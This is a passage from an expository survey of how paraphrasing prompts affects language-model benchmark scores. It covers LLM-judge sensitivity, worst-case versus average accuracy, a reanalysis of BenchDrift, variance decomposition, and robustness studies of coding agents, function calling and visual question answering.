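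Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found a similar problem when they rewrote the content of requests for a bare label or choice. Five compact models often replied in conversational prose, and only about 22% of the replies to reworded prompts contained the correct label as a whole word. The other 78% are not all wrong, since a model can explain the right answer without using the expected label. Prose should also count against the model only if the rewritten request still made clear that the user wanted just a label.

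If software files news items by reading the JSON, a reply with a missing bracket is a failure, and a judge that gave credit for "Sports" would overstate how often the system works. Comparing option probabilities would hide the failure, because that method always yields a choice. A person reading the same reply in a chat window would see the right category and might not notice the missing bracket, so the strict rule understates how often the system works for that person.

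The marking should therefore accept any output that its eventual reader can use. If a developer's software retries after an unreadable reply, the test should allow retries too. A benchmark that serves both kinds of use can report a strict and a lenient score, as *INCLUDE-2.0* does. The difference between the two scores shows how many answers the strict rule rejected only for their form.

### Judges that are sensitive to wording

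An LLM judge is itself a language model with a prompt, so rewording its instructions can change its verdicts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this with 25 judge models and 880 items. One pair of instructions asks whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate", with the same yes-or-no reply. Each judge saw every item under two instructions, and twice under each, so that the researchers could separate the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency:

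Cost of rewording = agreement between two runs of the same instruction − agreement between the two instructions

The average drop from rewording the instructions was 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, 5.7 points when they judged whether statements were true, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. After allowing for similarities between judges from the same developer, only the drops for coherence and truth clearly exceeded 2 points, the study's threshold for a meaningful effect. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions were equivalent, so some of the drop may reflect differences in meaning.

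Much of the drop in agreement between coherence ratings after rewording comes from the rating scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the five ratings to high and low, the drop shrank to 7.4 points. They also found that an inconsistent judge can look less sensitive to wording than it is. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself on 99.8% of coherence ratings through a direct connection, but on only 68.4% when it ran inside agent software. The measured drop from rewording was therefore smaller inside the agent software, at 12.4 points instead of 20.6, because agreement was already low before the wording changed.

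The judge in Hua and colleagues' study had an easier task, since it compared each reply with a correct answer instead of assessing whether a statement was true. Replacing it with GPT-4o mini changed no model's average on ARC-Challenge by more than 0.8 points. But a reference answer does not guarantee stable marking. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had judges rate answers to SQuAD questions from 1 to 5 against a reference. Rewording the judge's prompt changed the rank positions of four models in 43.3% of comparisons. Near-ties could explain many of those changes, since each test had only four models and 100 answers, but a yes-or-no match still looks safer than a rating.

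A researcher measuring a paraphrase gap can prevent much of this by giving the judge the same instructions and canonical question, whichever wording the tested model received. The judge's errors will then mostly cancel when the gap is calculated. They may not cancel fully if a paraphrase leads the model to write longer replies, because LLM judges tend to favour length and certain styles, as Janeiro and colleagues note.

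Marking errors of this kind cannot explain the failures of robots given reworded instructions, because LIBERO scores only the physical end state.

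## Averages, worst cases and noise

Even with perfect marking, the same answers can produce a mild or an alarming score, depending on whether the score is average or worst-case accuracy. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly under every wording tried. Suppose a model answers ten questions in five wordings each and gets 45 of the 50 answers right, an average of 90%. Its worst-case accuracy is 50% if the five failures fall on five different questions, but 90% if they all fall on one.

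Worst-case accuracy also depends on how many wordings the researchers try, because each new wording is another chance to fail. If a model succeeds on a question with probability S under each wording, independently of the others, it succeeds under all K wordings with probability S^K. With S = 0.95 and K = 20, that is about 36%. Here are three imaginary models that all average 95%:

| Model | Worst case, 1 wording | 5 wordings | 20 wordings | 100 wordings |
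|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% success on every question | 95% | 77% | 36% | 1% |
| 100% on half the questions, 90% on the other half | 95% | 80% | 56% | 50% |
| Always right on 95% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

A worst-case figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of wordings. A low figure also does not prove that wording matters. If the first model in the table fails purely at random, asking it the canonical wording 20 times gives the same worst-case figure of 36%. To attribute the drop to wording, a researcher has to show that 20 different wordings lower the figure more than 20 repeats of one wording.

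### BenchDrift's 61-point range

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues at IBM present BenchDrift, a program that rewords benchmark questions and counts how often a model's answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A language model, Mistral-Large, writes the new versions. Some change the style or switch between active and passive voice. Others swap names, reorganise the problem or recast it for a persona such as a chef or a detective. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, discards any version it classifies as having a different answer from the original. The model under test then answers each remaining version once, reasoning step by step, and a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, marks the answers.

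The researchers tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), MMLU and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics). On GSM8K, Microsoft's Phi-4 scores 93.4% on the canonical wordings. It answers 38.2% of the questions correctly under every wording and 99.2% under at least one. Across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, these worst-case and best-case scores differ by an average of 74.7 points.

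Much of that range comes from the number of attempts. An average of 20.2 rewordings per question survived the check, and some questions had as many as 92. When Thakur and colleagues randomly picked one rewording per question, about 20% of questions flipped. With five rewordings about 50% did, with ten about 62%, and with the full set 67%. (For this last analysis they put the full set at roughly 13 rewordings per question.)

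The results don't include average accuracy over the rewordings, which is needed to calculate a paraphrase gap, and the worst case puts only loose limits on it. Phi-4's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 38.2% in the worst case, which means it kept 41% of its right answers under every rewording. If each of 13 rewordings independently made it miss 7% of the questions it had got right, it would still get about 39% of them right under all 13. The fall is therefore compatible with an average drop of only 6 or 7 points. The average drop would have to be larger if Phi-4 tended to miss the same questions each time.

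*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports averages for 13 models, three of which also appear in BenchDrift. The first two columns of figures below come from that paper, and its average includes the canonical wording.

| Model on GSM8K | Canonical wording | Average over wordings | Canonical wording (BenchDrift) | Worst case (BenchDrift) | Best case (BenchDrift) |
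|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.8% | 87.6% | 27.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 18.8% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 87.0% | 48.0% | 4.4% | 88.8% |

Qwen2.5-7B's score drops 6 points by one summary statistic and 60 by the other. The choice of statistic can easily explain most of that difference, but it may not explain all of it because the two studies used different rewordings.

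An average can hide flips between wordings of a question, as it can between templates. On SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues graded each GPT-3.5 reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then took the most common grade across all wordings of each question. Accuracy by this majority grade was only 2.3 points below accuracy on the canonical wording, but the two grades differed for 22% of the questions.

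### Do stronger models depend more on wording?

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording. Their evidence is that when BenchDrift rewords the questions, strong models lose more correct answers than they gain, while weak models often show a net gain. Across the 24 combinations, the net loss rises almost linearly with the reported score (correlation 0.98).

Simple arithmetic would produce such a line even if all models were equally sensitive. Let R be the reported accuracy, a the share of right answers that at least one rewording breaks, and b the share of wrong answers that at least one rewording fixes. Then:

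Losses − gains = aR − b(1 − R) = (a + b)R − b

For any fixed a and b, the net drop in score rises with R. Suppose two models each lose 80% of their right answers and recover 80% of their wrong ones when the questions are reworded. If one starts at 95%, it loses 76 points and gains 4. If the other starts at 45%, it loses 36 and gains 44. The first seems fragile and the second seems to benefit from rewording, but only because the first has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to recover.

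Dividing the published losses and gains by the number of answers that could have changed gives a fairer comparison. These are the results for GSM8K:

| Model | Reported accuracy | Right answers lost | Wrong answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 60% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 59% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 68% | 85% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 86.2% | 82% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 77% | 85% |
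| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 94% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 91% | 78% |
| Granite-34B-Code | 48.0% | 97% | 78% |

This measure reverses the claim, because the strongest models keep about 40% of their right answers under every wording and the weakest keep less than 10%. The pattern is the same on MATH-Hard, where GPT-OSS-20B loses 74% and Mistral-7B loses 100%. On MMLU their losses are close (71% and 74%).

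The slope of the line also supports this. Averaged over the 24 combinations, models lose 81% of their right answers and correct 76% of their wrong ones. If those shares were the same for every model, losses minus gains would rise by about 1.6 points for each extra point of accuracy. The measured rise is 1.08 points, partly because stronger models lose a smaller share of their right answers.

Phi-4's best case cannot exceed 100%, so any score above 90% would be near the top of its 61-point range. The fact that its reported score is there is therefore not evidence that the canonical wording inflates it. Likewise, a "gain" for a weak model means that at least one of many rewordings worked, and the model's average could still have fallen.

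### How reliable are BenchDrift's figures?

Thakur and colleagues reran BenchDrift with three other combinations of language models doing the rewording, checking and marking, to test whether their results depended on that choice. The ranking of the tested models by fragility hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.98, but the losses were smaller. On average, 34.0% to 36.2% of questions went from right to wrong under at least one rewording, compared with 45.9% in the main set-up. The researchers describe this shift of up to 11.9 points as within their confidence intervals, but those intervals extend at most 4.4 points either way.

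One of the alternatives kept Mistral-Large as the writer and changed only the checker and the marker. This lowered average losses by 9.7 points, about a fifth of the total. The measured fragility therefore depends partly on which model is used to check that rewordings are valid and to mark the answers.

The researchers acknowledge that no people checked those decisions, and even a few mistakes can greatly lower worst-case accuracy. If 2% of rewordings are faulty, or the marker wrongly rejects 2% of right answers, then with 20 rewordings about a third of questions will have at least one false failure (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%), while average accuracy will fall by only 2 points.

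Some rewordings show signs of such faults. The most damaging kind, which turned 48.9% of right answers into wrong ones, splits a problem into a series of smaller questions. The paper's example is a problem about the thickness of four books. The reworded version, which the paper prints in shortened form, asks for each thickness but gives none of the measurements, and Phi-4 replies that it has too little information. If the full version also lacked the measurements, Phi-4 was right. BenchDrift also rewords long problems by removing content and adding ambiguity, which risks changing the problem.

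The kinds of rewording that lowered accuracy most were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fragility depends on the rewording rather than the model. But the same pattern would also appear if some kinds of rewording often made the question invalid.

Qwen3-8B's results raise a separate doubt, because it scores 48.0% on the canonical GSM8K wordings here and 93.2% on the same wordings in the study by Faghih and colleagues. Different samples of questions could not produce a 45-point difference, so something else in the set-up must have caused it, perhaps a limit that cut off long replies. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B correctly adds up the price of four apples at $3 and two oranges at $5, but is marked wrong when the sale moves to a farmers' market, which should not be hard for a model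 that can solve most of GSM8K.

Some of BenchDrift's other findings hold up better. Adding whitespace, which can hardly change a question's meaning, still made 11.7% of right answers wrong. Rewording made 18.5% of the models' most confident right answers wrong, compared with 38.1% of their least confident ones. A model's confidence therefore helps predict which answers will stay right after rewording, but not dependably.

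### Variation between questions, wordings and repeats

Instead of looking for the worst case, researchers can ask how much of the variation in results each source contributes. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues record every answer as 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) and split the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, into two parts:

Total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

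The first part is large if the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. The second is large if it gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. A question that the model gets right in half of its versions contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the second part before averaging, while one that it always gets right contributes nothing.

For most of the open models, differences between versions of the same question accounted for about half of the total variation. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, they accounted for more than a quarter. The versions include typos and stray characters as well as paraphrases, and each model answered each version only once, so any randomness in its replies counts as an effect of the prompt. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat their figure as an upper limit.

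Wording can account for half of the variance in a model's answers and still have little effect on its overall score. Suppose a model averages 90%. With answers scored 0 or 1, the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and half of that is 0.045. Such a split would arise if the model always got 81% of the questions right and 1% wrong, and the other 18% were coin tosses that depended on the wording. As long as the coin tosses were independent, they would largely cancel out in the overall score. Only effects that push many questions in the same direction, as typos do, would change the score much.

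Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied the variance of the average score instead of single answers. On MMLU, the terms involving prompt wording made up just 2.7% of it, and accuracy under four templates ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. About 80% of the variance came from the choice of questions. Leaving out his terms for judges, models and sampling settings, the formula is:

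Variance of the score = Q/N + W/V + I/(N × V) + E/(N × V × R)

Here N is the number of questions, V the number of templates and R the number of repeats. Q is the variance between questions, and W is the variance between templates in how much they raise or lower scores across all questions. The variance I comes from effects specific to one question under one template, and E comes from chance differences between repeats.

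Adding questions shrinks every term except W/V. A benchmark with thousands of questions and one template can therefore have a very narrow reported margin of error that doesn't account for the choice of template. Messing found in simulations that such margins miss the true value more often as questions are added. When he estimated MMLU accuracy from a limited pool of questions, the error stopped falling once every question had been used under a single template. Using the remaining budget for more templates eventually halved the error.

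The formula fits templates, which apply to every question. A paraphrase usually belongs to just one question, so its effect is mostly part of I, unless all the paraphrases share a style that generally improves or worsens the model's performance.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, asked how well a single prompt set-up shows which questions a model finds hard. They gave 2,365 science questions from ARC-Easy to 15 open models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered every question in 32 configurations, which combined four instruction wordings, four orders of the answer options, and prompts with or without two solved examples. Their reliability coefficient is the share of the differences between questions in one configuration that comes from lasting differences in difficulty. For the average of K configurations, it rises according to a formula from educational testing:

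Reliability of K configurations = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of one

No model had a reliability above 0.65 with one configuration. With all 32, every model that did better than guessing reached at least 0.85, and most exceeded 0.94. By the formula, a model that starts at 0.65 needs five configurations to reach 0.9, and one that starts at 0.36 needs 16.

Qwen2.5-7B had one of the highest single-configuration reliabilities, about 0.65, and its accuracy stayed within 1.1 points across all 32 configurations. One configuration is enough to measure its average accuracy on this test, but gives only a rough idea of which questions it will get wrong. The reliability coefficients don't measure sensitivity to paraphrase alone, because Li and Ni also varied the option order and scored answers by option probabilities. Hua and colleagues showed that this scoring method can exaggerate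 the effect of templates.

### Fifty attempts at one task

The same reasoning shows how to divide a limited number of attempts between wordings and repeats. Suppose a robot task has an average success rate of 50% over users' wordings, and the success rates of individual wordings have a standard deviation of 0.30, so that some work about 80% of the time and others about 20%. Attempts with the same wording have a standard deviation of 0.40, because the two variances add up to the total variance of 0.5 × 0.5 (0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25).

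With V wordings drawn at random and 50 rollouts in total, the standard error of the estimated average is √(0.09/V + 0.16/50).

| Wordings | Rollouts per wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.07 |

Fifty rollouts with one wording give the success rate for that wording with a standard error of about 6 points. That result typically differs by 31 points from the success rate users would see, and a thousand rollouts would barely reduce the error. Trying fifty wordings once each takes the same robot time and gives an error less than a quarter as large. Robot benchmarks that repeat a canonical instruction dozens of times mostly reduce the error from variation between rollouts, which is much smaller than the error from relying on one wording.

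If each wording is tried only once, though, and "get the burner going" fails, nobody can tell whether the robot misunderstood it or was unlucky. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks graded by language models, points out that a study cannot estimate its own noise from single runs, and uses three repeats for that reason. In the example, 25 wordings with two rollouts each would show how often identical attempts have different outcomes, and the standard error would rise only from 0.07 to 0.08.

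How much repeats help also depends on the task. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that lasting differences between problems accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in results on a coding benchmark, depending on the model. Repeats can reduce only the remaining variance, so even an unlimited number would shrink the standard error of the average score by about 23% at the low end of that range and by less than 3% at the high end.

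Evaluators often make a language model always choose its most probable next token, as Thakur and colleagues did, so they don't have to repeat runs. But chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so this setting hides some of the variation that users would see. It also doesn't guarantee identical runs. Messing cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced a standard deviation in accuracy of up to nine points under this setting.

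### Choosing a summary by its use

The idea of matching the summary to the purpose goes back to *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), which tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using many paraphrases of each task's instructions and collecting about 6.5 million answers. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in requests for a word without a given letter lowered the success rate of one version of Google's Flan-T5 by an average of 28 points and raised that of a larger version by 46.

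Mizrahi and colleagues proposed three summaries:

- The maximum, the score under the best instruction, suits a developer who will put users' input into one fixed template and can choose that template.
- The average suits a company that is presenting a new model and wants to show how well it copes with different phrasings.
- A combined score, the maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)), suits someone choosing a model for a general chatbot, which needs to be both capable and steady.

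On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B had a maximum score of 0.74 and an average of 0.17. Its combined score is therefore 0.74 × 0.43, or about 0.32. The model might suit a developer who has a good template, but it would not suit people typing their own instructions.

Chance can raise the maximum score just as it can lower the worst-case score. If 200 templates all had a true success rate of 50%, and each were tested on its own random sample of 100 questions, the highest score would be about 64%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to confirm the highest-scoring template on new questions.

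They also checked the automatic paraphrases by hand. About 90% were correct on one benchmark and 84% on another, but removing the incorrect ones hardly changed how the models ranked by any of the three summaries. This is reassuring for averages but not for worst-case accuracy, where one bad paraphrase is enough to make a model fail a question.

Whether an average is useful depends on which conditions it combines. Li and Ni average over details that a published result would not mention, such as the exact wording of the instructions, but separate results by details it would mention, such as the number of solved examples. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples and lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two conditions would put Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points, which is wrong for anyone who uses no examples. The reversal also depended on how the examples were presented,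 since Llama's accuracy no longer dropped when they appeared as earlier turns of a chat.

Testing hundreds of templates on every question takes a lot of compute. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, which runs only a small share of the template-question pairs, chosen so that each template and each question gets about the same number of runs. It then fits a statistical model in which the chance of a right answer depends on how helpful the template is minus how hard the question is. For example, a template that raises the chance from 50% to 73% on one question would raise it from 88% to 95% on an easier one. The fitted model is used to estimate results for the remaining pairs. On MMLU, this gave accurate estimates of how scores were spread over 100 templates, using only as many runs as testing two templates on every question.

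The result is a full range of scores, and evaluators can use whichever point they need. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the median for typical performance and the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve. They suggest the 5th percentile, the score that 95% of templates beat, for users with no skill in prompting. Unlike worst-case accuracy, a percentile stabilizes as the number of templates grows, so studies that use different numbers of templates can be compared.

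The 5th percentile of template scores differs from worst-case accuracy, which is the share of questions answered correctly under every template. If two templates each score 90% but fail on different questions, the lower template score is 90%, but only 80% of questions are answered correctly under both. The 5th percentile describes the unluckiest 5% of users only if the templates are as common among users as they are in the test. PromptEval needs fewer runs because it uses a template's results on some questions to predict its results on others. A paraphrase written for a single question provides much less data for such predictions, so the reduction in runs may not extend to questions that users phrase themselves.

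## Coding and tool-using agents given requests as users write them

An agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files or call other programs, then use the results to decide what to do next. The best-known test of coding agents, SWE-bench, uses real bug reports and feature requests, called issues, from open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent gets an issue and the project's code, and it succeeds if its changes pass a set of tests. As in LIBERO, wording can't affect the scoring, because the tests check only the code. But each task has only one wording, which somebody wrote for the project's maintainers.

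Developers' requests to coding agents differ from the issues used in benchmarks. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 1,229 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents. About 87% of the real requests were casual in tone, while 94% of the benchmark issues were formal. They differed even more in content. Of the real requests, 64% only stated the problem, compared with 2.5% of the issues. Only 5% of real bug-fix requests described what the software should do instead, compared with 74% of the benchmark bug reports. Real requests still averaged 1,427 characters, probably because some users paste in long error messages, while task descriptions in the standard benchmarks averaged 1,672 to 2,776.

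The tasks users request also differ from those in benchmarks. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 agent sessions from JetBrains programming tools and studied the third in which users sent at least three messages. In these sessions, users asked questions about the code, made plans, reviewed and reorganised code, and switched between such tasks. The mix of tasks was markedly different in three public collections of sessions. Rewriting SWE-bench issues therefore makes the wording more realistic but doesn't change which tasks are tested.

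### Rewording a request and leaving information out

A short request differs from a bug report in two ways at once, and an invented example shows why they need separate tests.

| Version | Request |
|---|---|
| Original | "average() raises a ZeroDivisionError when the list is empty. It should return 0 instead." |
| Paraphrase | "if you give average() an empty list you get a ZeroDivisionError, make it return 0" |
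| Short version | "average() crashes on an empty list, fix it" |

Suppose the project's test checks that the function returns 0, and that an agent repairs the crash in 80% of attempts under any wording. It scores 80% on the first two versions. On the third, it has to guess what the function should do with an empty list. If it chooses 0 half the time, and otherwise makes the function return nothing or raise a clearer error, its score drops to 40%. A skilled programmer given the same message would have to guess too. The 40-point drop comes from the missing half-sentence, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to wording. A drop from 80% to 70% on the paraphrase would be a paraphrase gap.

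An estimate of how often users will get what they want should include both drops, since users often leave things out. But tests can exaggerate the harm from an omission. A user who never thought about empty lists might be happy with a clearer error message, even though it fails the test.

*When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) contains a more extreme omission. One of its programming tasks is to check whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit, but the incomplete version is only to check whether they differ. A program that follows the incomplete version exactly will fail the original tests.

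Few studies test both rewording and omission on the same tasks. RealSWE does so for bugs and features in whole projects, and *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this for short programs.

### Rewritten SWE-bench issues

The earlier paper *Saving SWE-Bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, rewrote benchmark tasks as user-style requests, using patterns from real developers' interactions with agents. Kim and colleagues point out that these rewrites changed several properties of a request at once, so it is hard to tell whether a drop in success came from the wording or from missing information.

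To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the sentences of each issue by the kind of information they contain. For a bug, these are the problem, the steps to reproduce it, the desired behaviour, the computing environment and anything else. For a feature, they are the request, the motivation and anything else. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the text in the casual, imperative style most common among real requests, leaving code, error messages and file paths unchanged. Human annotators judged that 99 of 100 sampled rewrites kept all the task information. The researchers could then produce many versions of the same 381 tasks by including or omitting each kind of information.

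In the set of versions that matches real usage, about three-quarters of the requests state only the problem or the feature wanted, and the rest add miscellaneous details. Seven models attempted each task three times in the same simple agent software. All seven scored lower than on the original issues, by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points, with an average drop of 6.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest of them, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average drop was 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on features.

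The researchers then ran four of the models on versions that lost information step by step. These are the average changes in success rate at each step, in percentage points:

| Step | Bug fixes | Feature requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the issue, keeping all information | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Remove miscellaneous details and, for bugs, environment and reproduction steps | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| Remove the desired behaviour (bugs) or the motivation (features) | −8.0 | −3.4 |

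On bug fixes, about four-fifths of the drop in task success came from leaving out what the software should do. Rewording had no statistically significant effect for any of the four models on either type of task, but the estimates for single models are imprecise. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on feature requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The rewording was also fairly mild, because all the technical text stayed the same and each task had only one complete rewrite.

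The 6.4-point fall may be larger than it would be across all of SWE-bench. Kim and colleagues kept only tasks that included every kind of information, so that they could create every version of each task. About a quarter of the benchmark's bug reports never state the desired behaviour, so removing it can't make those tasks harder.

MiMo V2.5 Pro had the most notable change in rank, rising from fourth place to second on the realistic requests and gaining 3.7 points relative to Qwen3.7 Plus. The gain is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.04), but the seven models form 21 pairs, and one such result among them could easily occur by chance.

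### Programs written from reworded descriptions

Akli and colleagues tested ten models on HumanEval, which has 164 short programming problems, and LiveCodeBench, which uses contest problems. The contest problems usually repeat the same requirements in a description, a list of constraints and worked examples. GPT-5-mini altered the problems by replacing precise words with vaguer ones, removing one requirement, or adding typos and formatting errors.

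One HumanEval problem, for instance, asks the model to insert a number between every two consecutive elements of a list. A vaguer version says "between neighboring entries" and renames the function, and an incomplete version says only to insert the number into the list. Both keep an example in which inserting 4 into [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 4, 2, 4, 3], so a model can still infer the missing requirement.

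On HumanEval, only 40 answers went from wrong to right for every 100 that went from right to wrong. On LiveCodeBench, the figure was 99. Akli and colleagues attribute the difference partly to repetition in LiveCodeBench problems, which makes up for damage to any one part. They also argue that altering a problem can help by removing a phrase that suggests the wrong method. In one case, deleting an upper limit on road lengths led a model to the right algorithm for a route-planning problem.

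Equal gains and losses are weak evidence for the second explanation, because a model whose answers vary at random will also produce about as many gains as losses between two runs on identical prompts. The researchers found 69 LiveCodeBench problems on which altered prompts consistently helped several models. This is better evidence, but some of those results could still be due to chance, given that there were 1,055 problems. Random variation can't explain the excess of losses on HumanEval. Memorisation might explain it, since earlier work found that 8% to 18% of HumanEval overlaps with training data.

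Paraphrase can even help when the task is to build a whole application. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on three versions of each of 38 tasks, running each version three times. The average score for working features was 0.42 with the original wording, 0.49 with a paraphrase and 0.50 with a clarified version. The paraphrase scored about 7 points higher than the original, but 38 tasks are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that difference.

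*Code Roulette* (2025) found that synonyms and paraphrases changed the code models wrote much less than typos did. But it measured how similar the new code was to the code from the original prompt, which doesn't show whether task success dropped, since two programs can look very different and both work.

### Choosing a function and filling in its arguments

Many agents act by function calling, in which the model picks a function from a list, such as one that fetches a weather forecast, and fills in its arguments, such as the city. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) took 200 requests from the Berkeley function calling leaderboard and had Llama 3.1 70B paraphrase them without changing any values. One of the researchers checked 50 paraphrases and found that none changed the meaning.

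Success fell by 7 to 17.5 points, or 13.7 on average, for eight of the nine models tested. The published figures for the ninth are inconsistent. Of the eight, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost the least and the small model Granite 3.1 8B lost the most. Most studies of text questions have found much smaller drops.

Most of the fall probably comes from the marking. One original request asks about humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the paraphrase says "Miami,FL". The models then passed "Miami, FL" to the forecast function, but the marking program accepted only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL". Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70% to 90% of errors were mismatched argument values like this, and they blame the marking for most of the failures. If all those mismatches were valid answers, the average fall would be about 1 to 4 points, but some may really have been wrong, which would make it larger.

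Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested seven newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, on simulated tools. The models succeeded about 99% of the time on unaltered requests, and averaged 96%, 87% and 49% on lightly, moderately and heavily altered ones. The alterations included missing details, distracting context and contradictory instructions as well as indirect phrasing, so the fall to 49% does not measure the effect of paraphrase alone. A heavily altered request may contradict itself, in which case a sensible assistant would ask which instruction to follow. *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (2024), an older study, found models "relatively stable" when GPT-3.5 shortened or lengthened users' requests while preserving the key information.

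### Asking, exploring and trying again

Unlike a model answering a multiple-choice question, which has only the question, a coding agent can also read the project, run the program and see its first attempt fail. Some agents can also ask the user. Most of the evidence on whether this helps is about requests with missing information rather than odd wording.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing detail. Agents worked either from the shortened issue alone or from the shortened issue plus answers to questions they could ask a simulated user, another copy of GPT-4o that had the full issue. Asking questions significantly improved the performance of all the models tested. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 up to 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. The answers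 supplied missing facts without changing the wording of the request, so missing facts must account for much of the original drop in success.

However, the models rarely asked questions unless told to, and the prompt in this experiment required them to ask. The simulated user was also unusually helpful. It always replied, and it had a complete description of the bug and the names of the files that needed changing. A real user who types "fix it" may not yet have decided how the code should behave.

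Agents that can't ask the user questions sometimes do more work instead. When Claude Sonnet 4 had only the short issue, it explored the code extensively and tried several solutions. In RealSWE, where agents also couldn't ask questions, six of the seven models cost more to run on the realistic requests, but the extra work did not bring their success rates back to the original level. An agent can often reproduce a crash by running the program, which may be why removing the reproduction steps did so little harm. It is much less likely to learn from the code what the user wants to happen instead.

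Access to the code might also explain why rewording alone hardly mattered in RealSWE. An agent that misreads a phrase can look up the function the phrase refers to and correct itself. Nobody has tested this by giving the same model the same paraphrases with and without the project's code, and the tasks in RealSWE may have been easy to understand in either style. More reasoning does not always help. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-5.4 mini to think step by step about a function's arguments, its success stayed at 21 of 30 altered requests, because its mistakes began earlier, when it chose the wrong function.

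Even a user who eventually supplies every requirement may not get the success rate a benchmark reports. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user starts with incomplete instructions, adds requirements as the work goes on and criticises the results. Success still means passing the original tests. The strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks as they did with full instructions at the start. Failing to get information from the user was rarely the only problem. The agents also introduced bugs, forgot earlier requirements and broke working code as feedback accumulated.

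When an agent controls live systems, a wrong guess can do more damage than a failed test. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on instructions for running and maintaining software. It varied how clearly the instructions identified their goal and target, but kept the system and the safe action the same. The agents sometimes acted on the wrong target, mainly when the instruction didn't make clear which one the user meant. Signs that a mistake would have wide effects changed their behaviour little.

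## Questions about images and sound

A multimodal model takes images, video or sound as input along with text. Rewording a question about a photograph doesn't change the photograph, so the model has the same evidence under every wording. But a wrong answer is harder to diagnose than in a text-only test, because the model may have misinterpreted either the question or the picture.

### Rewording questions about photographs

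*Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced VQA-Rephrasings, the first dataset for measuring how well visual question answering models handle paraphrased questions. It takes one question for each of 40,504 images from VQA v2.0, a standard benchmark of short questions about photographs. People who saw each question and its correct answer wrote three paraphrases of it. Other people then checked the 121,512 paraphrases and rejected about 1% because they changed the question's intent or were ungrammatical. The first group rewrote those.

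MUTAN, one of the four models tested, scored 59.1% on the canonical wordings and 46.9% on the paraphrases, a gap of 12.2 points. The other three scored between 51% and 56% on the paraphrases.

Some of MUTAN's gap may come from how VQA is built and scored. Its training questions and original test questions come from the same collection and probably share a style that the paraphrases lack. Scoring also compares a model's answer with the answers people gave to the original wording, so a model can lose credit for a correct answer if a paraphrase makes "sofa" a more natural reply than "couch".

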